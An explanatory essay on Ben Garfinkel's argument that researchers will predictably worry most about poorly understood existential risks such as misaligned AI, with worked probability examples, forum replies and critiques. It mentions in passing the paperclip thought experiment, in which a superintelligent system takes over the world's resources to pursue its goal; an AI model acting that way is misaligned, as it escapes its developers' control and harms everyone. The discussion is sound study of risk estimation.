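# Ben Garfinkel's argument that we will worry more about speculative risks

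## What Garfinkel's post claims

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence are among the usual candidates, and a small community of researchers tries to estimate how likely each one is to cause such a catastrophe. None has ever happened, so the researchers have no past cases to count, and for some of the candidates they have very little other evidence.

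Ben Garfinkel, then an AI governance researcher in Oxford, published a short essay called *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* on 29 May 2022. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Garfinkel argued that people who study existential risks will predictably worry most about the speculative ones, meaning those for which good data, tested models and clear-cut arguments are scarce. His main example was misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. He thought this worry would probably look excessive in hindsight but was not unreasonable at the time.

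Garfinkel belonged to the community he was describing. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a question-and-answer thread on the same forum, he introduced himself as a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He had also questioned the case for AI risk for some years. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a conference talk, Garfinkel (2018) argued for "measured skepticism". Later, in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, he said he would want much better analysis before urging people to leave other useful work for AI.

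### The ranking in *The Precipice*

The essay starts from an observation. How much the community worries about a risk correlates with how hard the risk is to analyse. Garfinkel's evidence is a ranking from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, who also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Ord gave his own probability that each of the main risks would cause an existential catastrophe within about a hundred years. Aird (2020) copied the figures into a public database of such estimates:

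| Risk | Ord's probability of existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|
| Misaligned ("unaligned") AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks of human making | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks of human making, including nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
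| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Garfinkel's list stops at climate change and omits other environmental damage, which Ord rated equally likely. The lower rows of Ord's table also fit Garfinkel's observation. Asteroid impacts, about which scientists have a good deal of evidence, come last. Dangers that nobody has thought of yet, which are very hard to analyse, rank near the top. Ord called AI "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book", which Garfinkel quotes in a footnote.

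One author's guesses are weak evidence for a claim about a community, and Ord warned readers to rely on his only for the order of magnitude. But an older set of estimates in the same database shows a similar pattern. The median answers at a Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in 2008 put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% from superintelligent AI, 5% from nanotechnology weapons, 2% from the worst engineered pandemic and 1% from nuclear wars. The two sets are probably not independent, since Aird cautions that many of the people who gave such estimates had likely seen one another's.

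Ord had reasons for his 1 in 10 estimate for AI beyond being unable to rule the risk out. In an interview that Aird quotes, he put the chance of something more intelligent than humanity appearing this century at about 50%, and the chance of humanity then losing control of its future at about 20%, partly because the people working on alignment find the problem so difficult. For nuclear war, he multiplied a 5% chance of a full-scale war by a 2% chance that it would end human potential, and said he had started with a higher figure and lowered it while researching the book. The nuclear estimate is an example of what Garfinkel describes, since Ord could study the risk and became less worried as he did. Misaligned AI may top Ord's list because it is the most dangerous risk on it or because it is the least understood, and we can't tell which from the ranking. Garfinkel argues that being poorly understood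 could be enough to put it there.

### The argument step by step

A credence is how probable a person thinks a claim is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A major risk, in Garfinkel's usage, is a danger with a high actual probability of causing existential catastrophe, whatever anyone believes about it.

1. A few proposed dangers are plausible enough that someone who has heard of them and thought a little can reasonably give a credence of about 10% to each one's being a major risk.
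2. The same person must then give a credence of about 90% to its not being one.
3. Suppose that clarity arrived, in the form of evidence or argument good enough to show whether the danger is a major risk. The person should think it about 90% likely that clarity would lower the worry, and about 10% likely that it would raise it.
4. Clarity is much easier to get for some dangers than for others.
5. Worry about the easily analysed dangers will therefore mostly fall, while worry about the others stays roughly where it began.

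After enough research, the risks that still worry people will tend to be those that research could not clarify. This can happen even if all the risks seemed equally threatening at first and the ones that remain unclear are no worse than the rest.

It matters that the opening step refers to only "a few" plausible dangers, because if the supply were unlimited, some would be both real and easy to recognise, and everyone would rank those first. In the comments, Garfinkel suggested that the set might contain only nuclear war, misaligned AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, climate change, and overpopulation or resource depletion. He called the 10% figure a bit arbitrary, and other commenters disputed it.

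Garfinkel took part of his inspiration from Greg Lewis's post "Rational Predictions Often Update Predictably". In a footnote, he explained the word "expect" in his title. In probability theory, an expected value is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A rational person cannot expect, in that sense, to hold a lower credence later, because their present credence should already equal the weighted average of their possible later ones. Garfinkel used the word in its everyday sense, for what will most likely happen. He wrote that a less ambiguous title might have been "We will predictably worry more about speculative ..."

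### Climate change and misaligned AI

To show how much two risks can differ in step 4, Garfinkel suggests comparing 80,000 Hours' articles on climate change and AI. People who study the existential risk from climate change have climate models with a decent claim to validity. They also have a historical record of the effects of earlier large changes in global temperature, and they can observe how well humans and other species survive in different local climates. Their basic concepts, such as temperature and sea level, are precise, and scientists validated them long ago, so researchers who disagree are at least disagreeing about the same quantity.

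People who study misaligned AI had nothing comparable in 2022. Garfinkel lists what they did have:

- abstract arguments built on ambiguous concepts such as "objectives" and "intelligence";
- rough analogies;
- the behaviour of existing AI systems, for instance ones that learn to play video games, which will probably differ a great deal from future systems;
- a single precedent, the evolution of human intelligence and human values, which differs from the AI case in important ways;
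- guesses about what future developers and governments will want and believe, in circumstances that nobody can yet see clearly.

Garfinkel argues that even if misaligned AI in truth poses very little risk to human survival, it is hard to see how anyone working from such materials could become really confident of that. It would also be hard to establish a high risk from them, but the person in step 1 starts at 10%, so the lack of clarity will most probably keep them from being reassured.

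Part of this contrast is now out of date. When Ord wrote his book, the leading systems played Go and Atari games, as he recalled in a podcast interview, *#131 Toby Ord* (2025), but systems that work in human language took over during the next five years. That change bears out Garfinkel's warning against drawing conclusions from the game-playing systems. It also gave researchers different systems to observe, and Ord said in the same interview that the case for AI risk was "certainly less speculative now", though he added that some bright people in the field still think it overblown.

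### What Garfinkel draws from it

The essay is a revised version of a shorter note that Garfinkel had posted on the forum earlier. In the note, he concluded that the community's particular worry about misaligned AI "might mostly reflect" the difficulty of analysing it. In the essay, he changed this to "might largely reflect", which leaves more room for other grounds for concern. In both versions, he offers the difficulty as a possible explanation and does not try to measure how much of the worry it accounts for.

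He then argues that this origin would not make the worry irrational. He describes someone who thinks that clearer thinking would probably show that misaligned AI is not a far bigger problem than other risks. But this person cannot yet think that clearly, so they cannot rule out the small possibility that AI would then look much worse. That possibility has largely been ruled out for climate change. On balance, the person worries more about AI and works on it, knowing that the worry will probably seem excessive in hindsight. Garfinkel calls this attitude "completely coherent".

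The essay rewords this passage of the note more than any other. In the note, the person suspects that misaligned AI is "not that big a deal", which the essay weakens to "not a far bigger deal than other risks". The note defends worrying "far more" about AI, while the essay defends only worrying "more". The people who look back and shake their heads are "uncharitable observers" in the note, which suggests that the fault might be theirs. In the essay they are "better-informed future observers", who know something the worried person could not have known. The essay thus concedes more about how the worry may look in hindsight, without conceding that it is any less reasonable today.

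Garfinkel's last conclusion is about priors, the credences people hold before they see detailed evidence and analysis. Weak evidence can't change anyone's credence much, so people who start with different priors continue to disagree. Garfinkel had the impression that some of those most worried about AI start not far from 50%. They sometimes ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone, which seems to imply that it takes evidence to lower a high credence. Garfinkel counted himself among those who start with a low credence and feel that it takes arguments to raise it. He admitted that it is unclear how to choose a prior here, and even a bit unclear what the term means.

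He thought this made the unusually wide range of estimates for AI unsurprising. Among the entries that Aird collected in 2020, James Fodor put the existential risk from misaligned AI over a century at 0.05%, and Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 50%, a thousand times as high. The entries do not all measure quite the same thing. The figures for nuclear war in the same database vary by a similar ratio, from 0.005% to as much as 6%, so AI's range is unusual in how high it goes.

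### A misreading, and an exemption

One commenter tried to restate the argument but got it wrong. In this version, a flaw in human psychology makes people put every existential risk at about 10% by default, when the true probabilities are generally lower. People correct this error when they have information about the risk, which they lack for AI.

Garfinkel replied that he was assuming no flaw. He meant to describe how a rational person should change their views, or at least a boundedly rational one, who reasons well within limited time and knowledge. He suggested that the confusion came from his using two notions of probability without separating them. One is credence, the odds at which a person would be willing to bet. The other is more objective, and is how often the catastrophe would happen if history were replayed a billion times with slight changes at the start. Whether a danger is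 a major risk depends on the objective probability, so a person can reasonably have a 10% credence that a danger is a major risk when it is not.

Garfinkel's example was overpopulation. In the 1960s and 1970s, many serious people feared that population growth and environmental depletion would soon cause a catastrophe. In hindsight, overpopulation was not a major risk, but someone who had just heard of *The Population Bomb* and noticed how many experts took the idea seriously could not have known that. Garfinkel thinks a credence of around 10% might have been reasonable for such a person. If someone gives 10% to each of ten such dangers and nine come to nothing, the credences were about right.

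*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, another post on the forum, differs from Garfinkel's argument in alleging error. It applies the optimizer's curse to rankings like Ord's. When people estimate many quantities with error and then pick the largest, they tend to pick one that they have overestimated. If an evaluator puts a threat with a true probability of 0.25% at 2%, and one with a true probability of 1% at 1.1%, the less likely threat ranks higher. In a simulation with a hundred threats and errors that often reached a factor of a hundred, the top-ranked threat was overestimated by a median factor of about 60,000. The post makes plain that this number depends heavily on guesses about how true risks and errors are distributed. Both arguments predict that speculative risks will crowd the top of the list. But if the optimizer's curse is at work and nobody has corrected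 for it, the estimates are too high now and people should cut them. Garfinkel's rational person has no such correction left to make, and has to wait for clarity that may not come.

Garfinkel added a footnote to the essay to exempt readers who believe that the available arguments, together with the evidence from evolution, count very strongly or almost decisively in favour of the view that AI progress leads to human extinction by default. These readers believe they already have a fairly clear picture of the risk, one that has raised their estimate of it, so his account of worry that persists for lack of clarity does not describe them. Garfinkel was addressing people who find the existing analysis of AI risk suggestive, perhaps strongly so, but still far from clear-cut.

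## Why clarity usually lowers worry

Someone who finds the case for a risk suggestive but not clear-cut can often predict which way better evidence will move them. Knowing that they will probably worry less next year doesn't mean they should worry less today, although it seems to. Gregory Lewis explained why it doesn't in the essay that partly inspired Garfinkel's.

### The expected-credence rule

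Lewis, in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, pointed out that forecasts on public platforms commonly drift in one direction, and argued that good reasoning often produces this drift. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had taken such drift as a sign of poor reasoning. Many people who follow forecasts believe that a rational forecaster's probabilities should move up and down at random, since any change the forecaster can foresee should already be in the forecast. They often compare this with the stock market, where investors who knew that a share would probably rise would buy it at once and push up the price.

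A rational person has to obey a weaker rule:

*c* = *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + …

Here *c* is the person's present credence, *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the credences they might hold later, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities of ending up at each. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale. The rule strictly limits how often large changes can happen. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) observed in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that a person who updates correctly can go from 5% to 100% at most 5% of the time.

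But the rule only requires the average change in credence to be zero. The direction of the change can still be predictable if a small move one way is much more likely than a large move the other way.

Lewis's main example is the 2022 French presidential election. That January, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election. Someone who agrees with them thinks the evidence so far favours Macron, and should think the next piece of evidence probably will too. If it does, the forecast might rise to 63%. Evidence against Macron would be more surprising, so it would move the forecast further, perhaps down to 54%. If the three-point rise is twice as likely as the six-point fall, the expected change is zero, so the forecaster has no reason to raise the forecast today even though it will probably rise.

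Lewis thinks the same holds for anyone who expects to know more later and isn't exactly at 50%. A forecaster at 60% who learned the truth would go to 100% six times in ten and to 0% four times in ten. A forecaster at 10% would fall to 0% nine times in ten. Joe Carlsmith has since used the same rule to argue that people who expect to grow more worried about AI should worry more now.

Lewis accepts that steady drift can also come from a forecaster who reacts too slowly to news. To tell the two apart, we would have to check a long record of forecasts against what happened. Events the forecaster put at 80% should have occurred about 80% of the time. Nobody has such a record for existential catastrophes. If someone's worry about a risk falls year after year, it may have started at a sensible level or far too high, and we can't tell which from the fall alone.

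### Two risks that start level

Suppose a person has 10% credence that each of two dangers is a major risk. Researchers can learn everything they need to know about one, the analysable risk, but nothing about the other, the speculative risk.

| Result of the research | Probability | Credence in the analysable risk | Credence in the speculative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analysable risk is not major | 90% | 0% | 10% |
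| The analysable risk is major | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Average of the two results | | 10% | 10% |

Nine times in ten, the person ends up more worried about the speculative risk. Their average credence in the analysable risk is still 10%, because the rare rise to 100% offsets the frequent falls to zero. So the claim that "we will predictably worry more about speculative risks" holds for the most likely outcome in this example, but not on average.

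Before the research is done, both risks stand at 10%, and the prediction gives the person no reason to rank the speculative one higher. If the analysable risk then turns out to be harmless, the person is right, on the evidence, to rank the speculative one higher. If the speculative risk is ever clarified too, there is a 90% chance that the earlier worry about it will look excessive.

Real research is seldom conclusive, so suppose instead that the researchers have a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the danger is real. Out of a hundred dangers like this one, ten are major risks and ninety are not. The test correctly flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags nine of the ninety. Half of the eighteen flagged dangers are real, so a bad result raises credence to 50%. Of the eighty-two that pass, only one is real, so a good result lowers credence to about 1.2%. The average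 is again 10%:

0.82 × 1.2% + 0.18 × 50% ≈ 10%

The speculative risk now ranks higher 82% of the time instead of 90%, because false alarms sometimes put the analysable risk above it. More testing removes most of these false alarms. After a second, independent test of the same quality, there is a 73% chance that both results are good, which lowers credence to about 0.1%. There is an 18% chance that the results conflict, which returns credence to 10%, and only a 9% chance that both are bad, which raises it to 90%.

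Some kinds of evidence will probably raise worry, even from a low start. For example, someone who gives a danger a 10% chance of being real might search for a proof of safety that can be found only if the danger isn't real. If the search has a 10% chance of success overall, success would lower their credence to zero, while failure, which is nine times as likely, would raise it to about 11%. Garfinkel's prediction should hold for evidence good enough to settle the matter, but it is less reliable for a field whose researchers keep looking for reassurance and not finding it, since each failure may slightly raise their worry.

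Garfinkel was describing a rational person, and Augenblick and Rabin give some reason to doubt that real forecasters behave like one. They measure uncertainty as a credence multiplied by one minus that credence, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in credence. For someone who updates correctly, movement should on average equal the uncertainty lost. This holds in the two-risk example, where uncertainty falls from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to zero and the average movement is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. But when Augenblick and Rabin checked more than three thousand people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, they found 20% more movement than the loss of uncertainty justified. On Betfair, a large betting market, the two quantities were close to equal for sporting events once the researchers had removed some trading noise.

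### An asteroid and its fainter twin

The asteroid 2024 YR4 is a case much like the two-risk example. A warning system called ATLAS spotted it in December 2024, with a slim chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. According to AAS Nova's *An Update on Asteroid 2024 YR4 from JWST* (2025), the probability rose to 3.1% by 18 February 2025 and then fell to nearly zero. The probability often rises before it falls in such cases because, as observations narrow the range of possible paths, the Earth takes up a growing share of that range until it drops out.

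That left the Moon, which NASA said the asteroid had a 4.3% chance of hitting. In February 2026, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues used the James Webb Space Telescope to find the asteroid again, when it was far too faint for telescopes on the ground. They calculated in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) that it would miss the centre of the Moon by about 22,900 km. The asteroid was on the same course as before, but astronomers now knew that course more precisely.

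De Wit and colleagues then considered an imaginary twin on the same orbit, about 10 metres across instead of about 60. Observers could also have discovered the twin in December 2024, but by early February it would have become too faint to follow from the ground, at a time when its chance of hitting the Earth was above 1%. Without the space telescope, nobody could have ruled out the impact. After 20 February, when the real asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth dropped below 1%, the twin would have looked more threatening, though both were on the same harmless path. The astronomers expect new surveys to find many more small objects like this, which will keep a non-zero impact probability "not because an impact is likely" but because there are too few observations.

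Neither object threatens humanity's survival, and asteroids of about 10 metres hit the Earth roughly once a decade. The comparison with misaligned AI is also imperfect, because astronomers base their initial 1% or 3% on measurements and well-tested mechanics, whereas the starting credence for AI is a disputed judgement.

### Slot machines and bandits

In the comments on *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, one reader compared the argument to a bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among levers with unknown payouts and learns about a lever by pulling it. The gambler could pull whichever lever has paid best so far. Under the "upper confidence bound" method, the gambler instead pulls the lever whose payout could plausibly be the highest, which favours levers the gambler knows little about. The commenter said that this optimistic method finds the best lever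 faster, although many of the pulls look poor in hindsight. People might therefore be right to spend more time on uncertain risks. But the commenter saw no reason to fear those risks more than others, since an ideal reasoner would know that the uncertain levers probably pay less than they seem to.

Garfinkel replied that a bandit problem treats learning about a risk and working to reduce it as the same action, when in practice they are often separate. He offered a different model with two slot machines, each of which either always pays or never pays. The gambler thinks each machine has a 90% chance of being the kind that never pays. Pulling a lever teaches the gambler nothing, because the payout is hidden. The gambler can learn only by doing research, which is easier for one machine than the other. The easier one might have a model number that the gambler can read out to the manufacturer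 over the phone, while the other has no markings.

Most likely, the gambler soon learns that the machine with the model number is almost certainly worthless, and still gives the unmarked one a 10% chance of paying. The gambler should then keep pulling the unmarked machine's lever. A pull stands for work to reduce a risk, which is worth doing only if the risk is real.

In this model, the unmarked machine is the better bet on the evidence, without counting the value of exploring, since the gambler doesn't pull the lever to learn. This answers the commenter's claim that uncertain risks deserve more study but no more fear, at least once research has cleared the alternatives. Before then, the commenter is right, because the machines are equally likely to pay and only the value of information could favour one over the other.

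### How many risks are on the list

One commenter replied that the slot machine analogy made sense but the explanation seemed incomplete, because one of the risks we can analyse should eventually prove real and become the top worry. The commenter suggested adding that society stops activities that are definitely dangerous, but can't stop AI progress until someone proves that it is dangerous. Proven risks would then drop off the list of worries because people had dealt with them.

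Garfinkel's simpler answer was that the list of serious candidates is short. How well this works depends on how many there are. If there are *n* analysable dangers, each with an independent 10% chance of being a major risk, the chance that research clears all of them is 0.9 to the power *n*. With five dangers, that chance is 59%, so a speculative risk would more likely than not be left at the top. It falls below 50% at seven dangers and is 12% at twenty, where the objection succeeds.

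Garfinkel's tentative list has six entries, and at least two of them, misaligned AI and nanotechnology, are hard to analyse. His reply therefore holds on his own figures, but only narrowly. It is even weaker if the research is only fairly good. With five dangers and a single test that is right 90% of the time, the chance that all five pass is about 37%, so at least one will probably rise to 50% and displace the speculative risk for a while. Further tests would expose the false alarms and bring that chance back up towards 59%.

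The calculation also assumes that the dangers are independent. If they depend on a common factor, such as how well humanity recovers from shocks, researchers are more likely to rule them all out. But each reassuring result would then also be some evidence against the speculative risk, so credence in it should fall below 10%.

### Why credence in a speculative risk has a floor

The two-risk example lets credence in the analysable risk fall all the way to zero. No real analysis can achieve that, because it may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out the consequences, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the same argument. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the analysis is sound. Then:

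P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "if". A scientist who calculates the probability of a disaster supplies only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if the calculation is right. Suppose that this is one in a million, that the analysis has a 1% chance of being flawed, and that the probability of disaster would be 5% if it were flawed. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

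or about 0.05%, which is 500 times the figure in the analysis. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Even if the analysis had concluded that the disaster was impossible, the total would still be about 0.05%, since P(X) can never be less than P(X | not A) × P(not A).

There is some basis for putting the chance of a serious flaw at 1%. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe how, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, physicists calculated that its chance of destroying the Earth by creating "strange matter" was below two in a billion per year. The calculation took about thirty steps, so even a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw.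 After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in the safety argument. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody could have observed anything else. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so this flaw had not made the collider seem safer than it was.

Physicists have quoted much smaller numbers. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk cited in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Anyone who accepted a number like that as their own credence would have to be almost inconceivably sure of the reasoning behind it.

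Ord and colleagues argue that when an analysis finds an extremely low risk, a hidden flaw is more likely to mean that the risk is higher than that it is lower, because practically any other value is higher. They add that, for the same reason, doubts about an argument that catastrophe is nearly certain should lower our credence in catastrophe. The chance of error therefore limits how confident people can reasonably be that AI will cause a catastrophe, as well as how confident they can be that it won't. For estimates in the middle, such as 10%, a small chance of error makes almost no difference.

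How far an analysis can lower a person's credence in a risk depends on how much they can trust it. Suppose a person starts with 10% credence that each of two dangers is a major risk, and researchers then conclude that neither is. If the reasoning about a danger is flawed, the person should go back to 10% for that danger. For the first, the chance of a flaw is 1%, so credence can fall to 0.1%. For the second, the argument rests on ambiguous concepts and loose analogies and has a 50% chance of being flawed, so credence can't fall below 5%. The person should worry fifty times as much about the second, poorly understood danger, even though the researchers reached the same conclusion about both.

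Researchers can lower the floor by finding a separate argument for the same conclusion. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in ten thousand. The Large Hadron Collider analysis that Mangano co-wrote gave three arguments that the machine would not create a dangerous black hole. First, any black hole should evaporate quickly. Second, one that didn't evaporate should be unable to lose its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have shown that charged black holes of this kind are harmless. Third, even if it could lose its charge, the survival of dense stars shows that it would grow too slowly to matter. Climate researchers can likewise check their models against past changes in temperature. The arguments about misaligned AI that Garfinkel listed in 2022 relied on the same few concepts, such as "objectives" and "intelligence",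 so a flaw in one was likely to be a flaw in several. Adding another argument of the same kind would have lowered the floor very little.

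## How high the starting credence should be

When researchers can't clarify a risk, people's credence in it stays close to where it started, so their lasting worry is only as reasonable as their starting credence. Suppose someone gives each of a hundred dangers a 10% chance of being a major risk. If about ten of them are, that person is well calibrated and is right to keep worrying about any that research can't settle. If only one is, the starting credence was far too high, and research will correct it only for the dangers it can settle.

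In both cases the worry about any one danger will probably look excessive in hindsight, because the danger turns out not to be a major risk 90% of the time in the first case and 99% of the time in the second. A single false alarm therefore hardly helps us tell a sensible starting credence from an inflated one. Garfinkel's tentative list of serious candidates has six entries, far too few to check a figure of 10%, so people who defend or dispute that figure need other arguments.

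### From "maybe" to 2% or 10%

One commenter on *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* doubted that "maybe that could be a huge threat" was enough for 10%. A great many things could provoke that reaction, the commenter wrote, and about 99% of them would later stop seeming plausible. Suppose that credence in those falls to 1%, and that credence in the remaining 1% of dangers rises to certainty. By the expected-credence rule, the credence today should be

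0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. The commenter regarded this as an upper limit, but added that a person could easily get to 10% on learning that many people who have thought hard about a danger are still worried.

A second commenter found this a little ungenerous to Garfinkel and changed the inputs. If a person considers only ten dangers and one of them proves certain to be catastrophic, the same calculation gives 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or about 11%. The two commenters disagree about how many dangers belong in the group, which the calculation can't determine.

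Garfinkel meant his 10% starting credence only for "the absolute most plausible category of risks". In his view, overpopulation once qualified because so many experts took it seriously. He wrote elsewhere in the thread that a reasonable person would start below 1% for most proposed risks, such as the collapse of honeybee populations.

Expert worry therefore has to account for most of the rise from 2% to 10%. To do so, it would have to be about five and a half times as common for real dangers as for false ones. This is possible, but experts also worried about overpopulation, which wasn't a major risk. To check the ratio, we would need a long list of dangers that experts once feared and a record of which ones were real.

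A 10% credence that something is a major risk also differs from a 10% chance of catastrophe. If "major" means an even chance of catastrophe, the person in Garfinkel's argument should put the chance of catastrophe at about 5%, plus a little in case the risk isn't major but causes a catastrophe anyway. That is roughly half of Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for misaligned AI.

### The case for starting near 50%

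Another commenter thought people could justify a much higher starting credence for AI. It is hard to get evidence about whether a very powerful technology would lead to extinction, but easier to judge how powerful the technology will be, and the commenter thought its power alone was very worrying. If people may well build AI systems more powerful than humans within a century, starting from 50% "might not be unreasonable". The commenter pointed to similar arguments by Richard Ngo, who compared advanced AI to a second intelligent species, and by Joe Carlsmith, who called the creation of agents far more intelligent than us "playing with fire".

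The 50% applies only if people build such systems. Ord used 20% for the same step to reach his total of 10%, so using the commenter's 50% would raise that total to 25%.

A person who knows little about the outcome has no obvious reason to start with a 50% credence in catastrophe. They could divide the possibilities into catastrophe and no catastrophe and give each one half, or divide them into catastrophe, great benefit and modest change and give each a third. Ignorance alone doesn't favour either division, so the commenter's case has to rest on the claim that greater power is dangerous.

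In his 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, Garfinkel criticised a related way of reaching high credences. Some writers on AI risk reason that most possible designs for an advanced AI system would have a dangerous property, so the system people eventually build will probably have it too. Garfinkel replied that most possible ways of building an airplane leave at least one window open. If each window can be open or closed, only one combination has them all closed, yet engineers reliably choose it. Predicting what a technology will be like requires knowing whether the process that produces it favours harmless designs. For AI, that depends on how well developers can recognise and correct dangerous aims, which we can't learn by counting designs.

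The choice of a 2%, 10% or 50% starting credence still matters after fairly strong evidence comes in. The table shows how each credence changes after evidence that is ten times as likely if the danger is real, or ten times as likely if it isn't.

| Starting credence | After alarming evidence | After reassuring evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 53% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 91% | 9% |

The person who began at 50% and then found reassuring evidence ends up about where Garfinkel's person began.

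### How unclear arguments could inflate the start

In his 2022 post, Garfinkel assumed that a person could reasonably start at about 10% and asked what would follow. He had argued separately, in a 2018 talk and a 2020 interview, that the published arguments for an AI catastrophe were too weak to justify the weight people gave them. Vague arguments might keep a person from being reassured, as he argues in the post. They might also have alarmed the person too much in the first place, though he doesn't assert that there.

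In the talk, Garfinkel said that most arguments for existential accidents with AI relied on toy thought experiments and "fuzzy, abstract concepts" such as optimization power, general intelligence and goals. In the best-known thought experiment, the owner of a paperclip factory tells a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as possible, and it takes over the world's resources to do so. Garfinkel granted that such stories have some force but was unsure how much they count as evidence.

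Garfinkel had trouble matching the paperclip story to real AI research. In the story, a system first becomes extremely capable and then receives a goal. In machine learning, roughly speaking, researchers first choose a goal or a form of feedback, and the system becomes more capable as it trains. The story also assumes that human preferences are too subtle for anyone to convey to a machine. But researchers had already trained systems to recognise faces and fly helicopters, tasks that nobody can specify precisely either. These objections weaken this particular story, but they don't show that training will give a system the aims its developers want. Garfinkel said he didn't mean any of his concerns to be decisive.

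He also worried that people had written little on either side. In 2018, the case for existential accidents consisted mostly of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays and a few shorter pieces. Many AI researchers who came across a summary of the case found it implausible, but hardly any sceptical experts had written a point-by-point rebuttal. Garfinkel thought social factors might make this worse. AI is fun to talk about, interest in it had become part of the community's culture, and nobody gets quick feedback on attempts to influence the distant future. He suggested watching for "justification drift", in which people's interest in AI stays constant while their reasons for it change.

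In 2020, Garfinkel told 80,000 Hours that he was more sympathetic to some of the newer arguments, but many of these had been made only in a couple of recent blog posts. He had found the classic arguments quite convincing when he first met them but had since developed a number of doubts, so by his later standards he had started out too confident in them. He still thought AI was among the best areas to work in, because the case for other ways of improving the long-term future wasn't decisive either and because so few people were working on AI.

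The forecaster Nuño Sempere discussed both the concepts and the shortage of critics in his 2023 essay *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, which objected to estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. He thought that many early arguments were about an idealised reasoning machine or a much stronger version of Eurisko, an early AI program, neither of which has much in common with modern systems. He wrote that imagining such machines is a good way to find things that could go wrong, but doesn't show that they will.

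Sempere used a tax on the value of land to show how an argument can mislead when its concepts are imperfect. In theory the tax distorts nobody's decisions, because the supply of land is fixed and the owner's choices don't affect the value of the site. This reasoning seems sound and has persuaded many people. But in practice somebody has to measure the value of the land separately from whatever stands on it, and that can introduce inefficiency. An argument about AI might fail similarly, at a step that looks harmless in theory.

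Sempere also thought that the balance of arguments was skewed. A small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments for AI risk, and no community had put the same effort into arguments against it. Someone whose first reaction is that the risk must be below one in a million will probably do something else rather than spend years as a critic. Newcomers who stay to argue tend to raise different objections, and believers can answer these one at a time without anyone weighing them all together. A fair-minded reader of the resulting arguments could end up with too high a credence, even though every argument was made honestly.

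A commenter who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that had long warned about AI, replied on the forum that this effect was minor. People had argued about AI risk for decades. Even if ten times as much effort goes into finding reasons for worry, the imbalance matters less after a thousand arguments than after ten, because few important ones are left to find. Readers can also judge the existing arguments directly. The commenter added that machine learning researchers, a much larger group, have financial and social reasons to argue that their work is safe.

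This reply is most useful to readers who can assess the arguments themselves. Readers who can't, and instead rely on how many thoughtful people seem worried, can still be misled by the selection effect Sempere described. Expert worry also raised the person's credence from 2% to 10% earlier. If the people who study a danger are mostly those who already found it alarming, their worry is weaker evidence than it looks.

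Even with his doubts, Sempere put the chance of doom at around 10%. His criticism is therefore a stronger reason to reject estimates of 80% than to reject middling ones. Another commenter in the same discussion was suspicious of the middling estimates too. The commenter thought people used 5% to mean that they couldn't rule the danger out, and asked why they should then choose 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 1,000.

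### The highest estimate is probably too high

The optimizer's curse can inflate a starting credence even if nobody is biased and all the arguments are known. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed how large it can be. Suppose three options are each worth zero, and an analyst estimates each one with a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative and has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so whoever chooses that option should expect to be disappointed, even though each estimate on its own is unbiased.

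Smith and Winkler recommended a correction they called "disciplined skepticism", in which the analyst moves each estimate towards what was reasonable to expect before making it. If errors and true values both follow a bell curve, the formula is

corrected estimate = *m* + (*v* / (*v* + *e*)) × (estimate − *m*)

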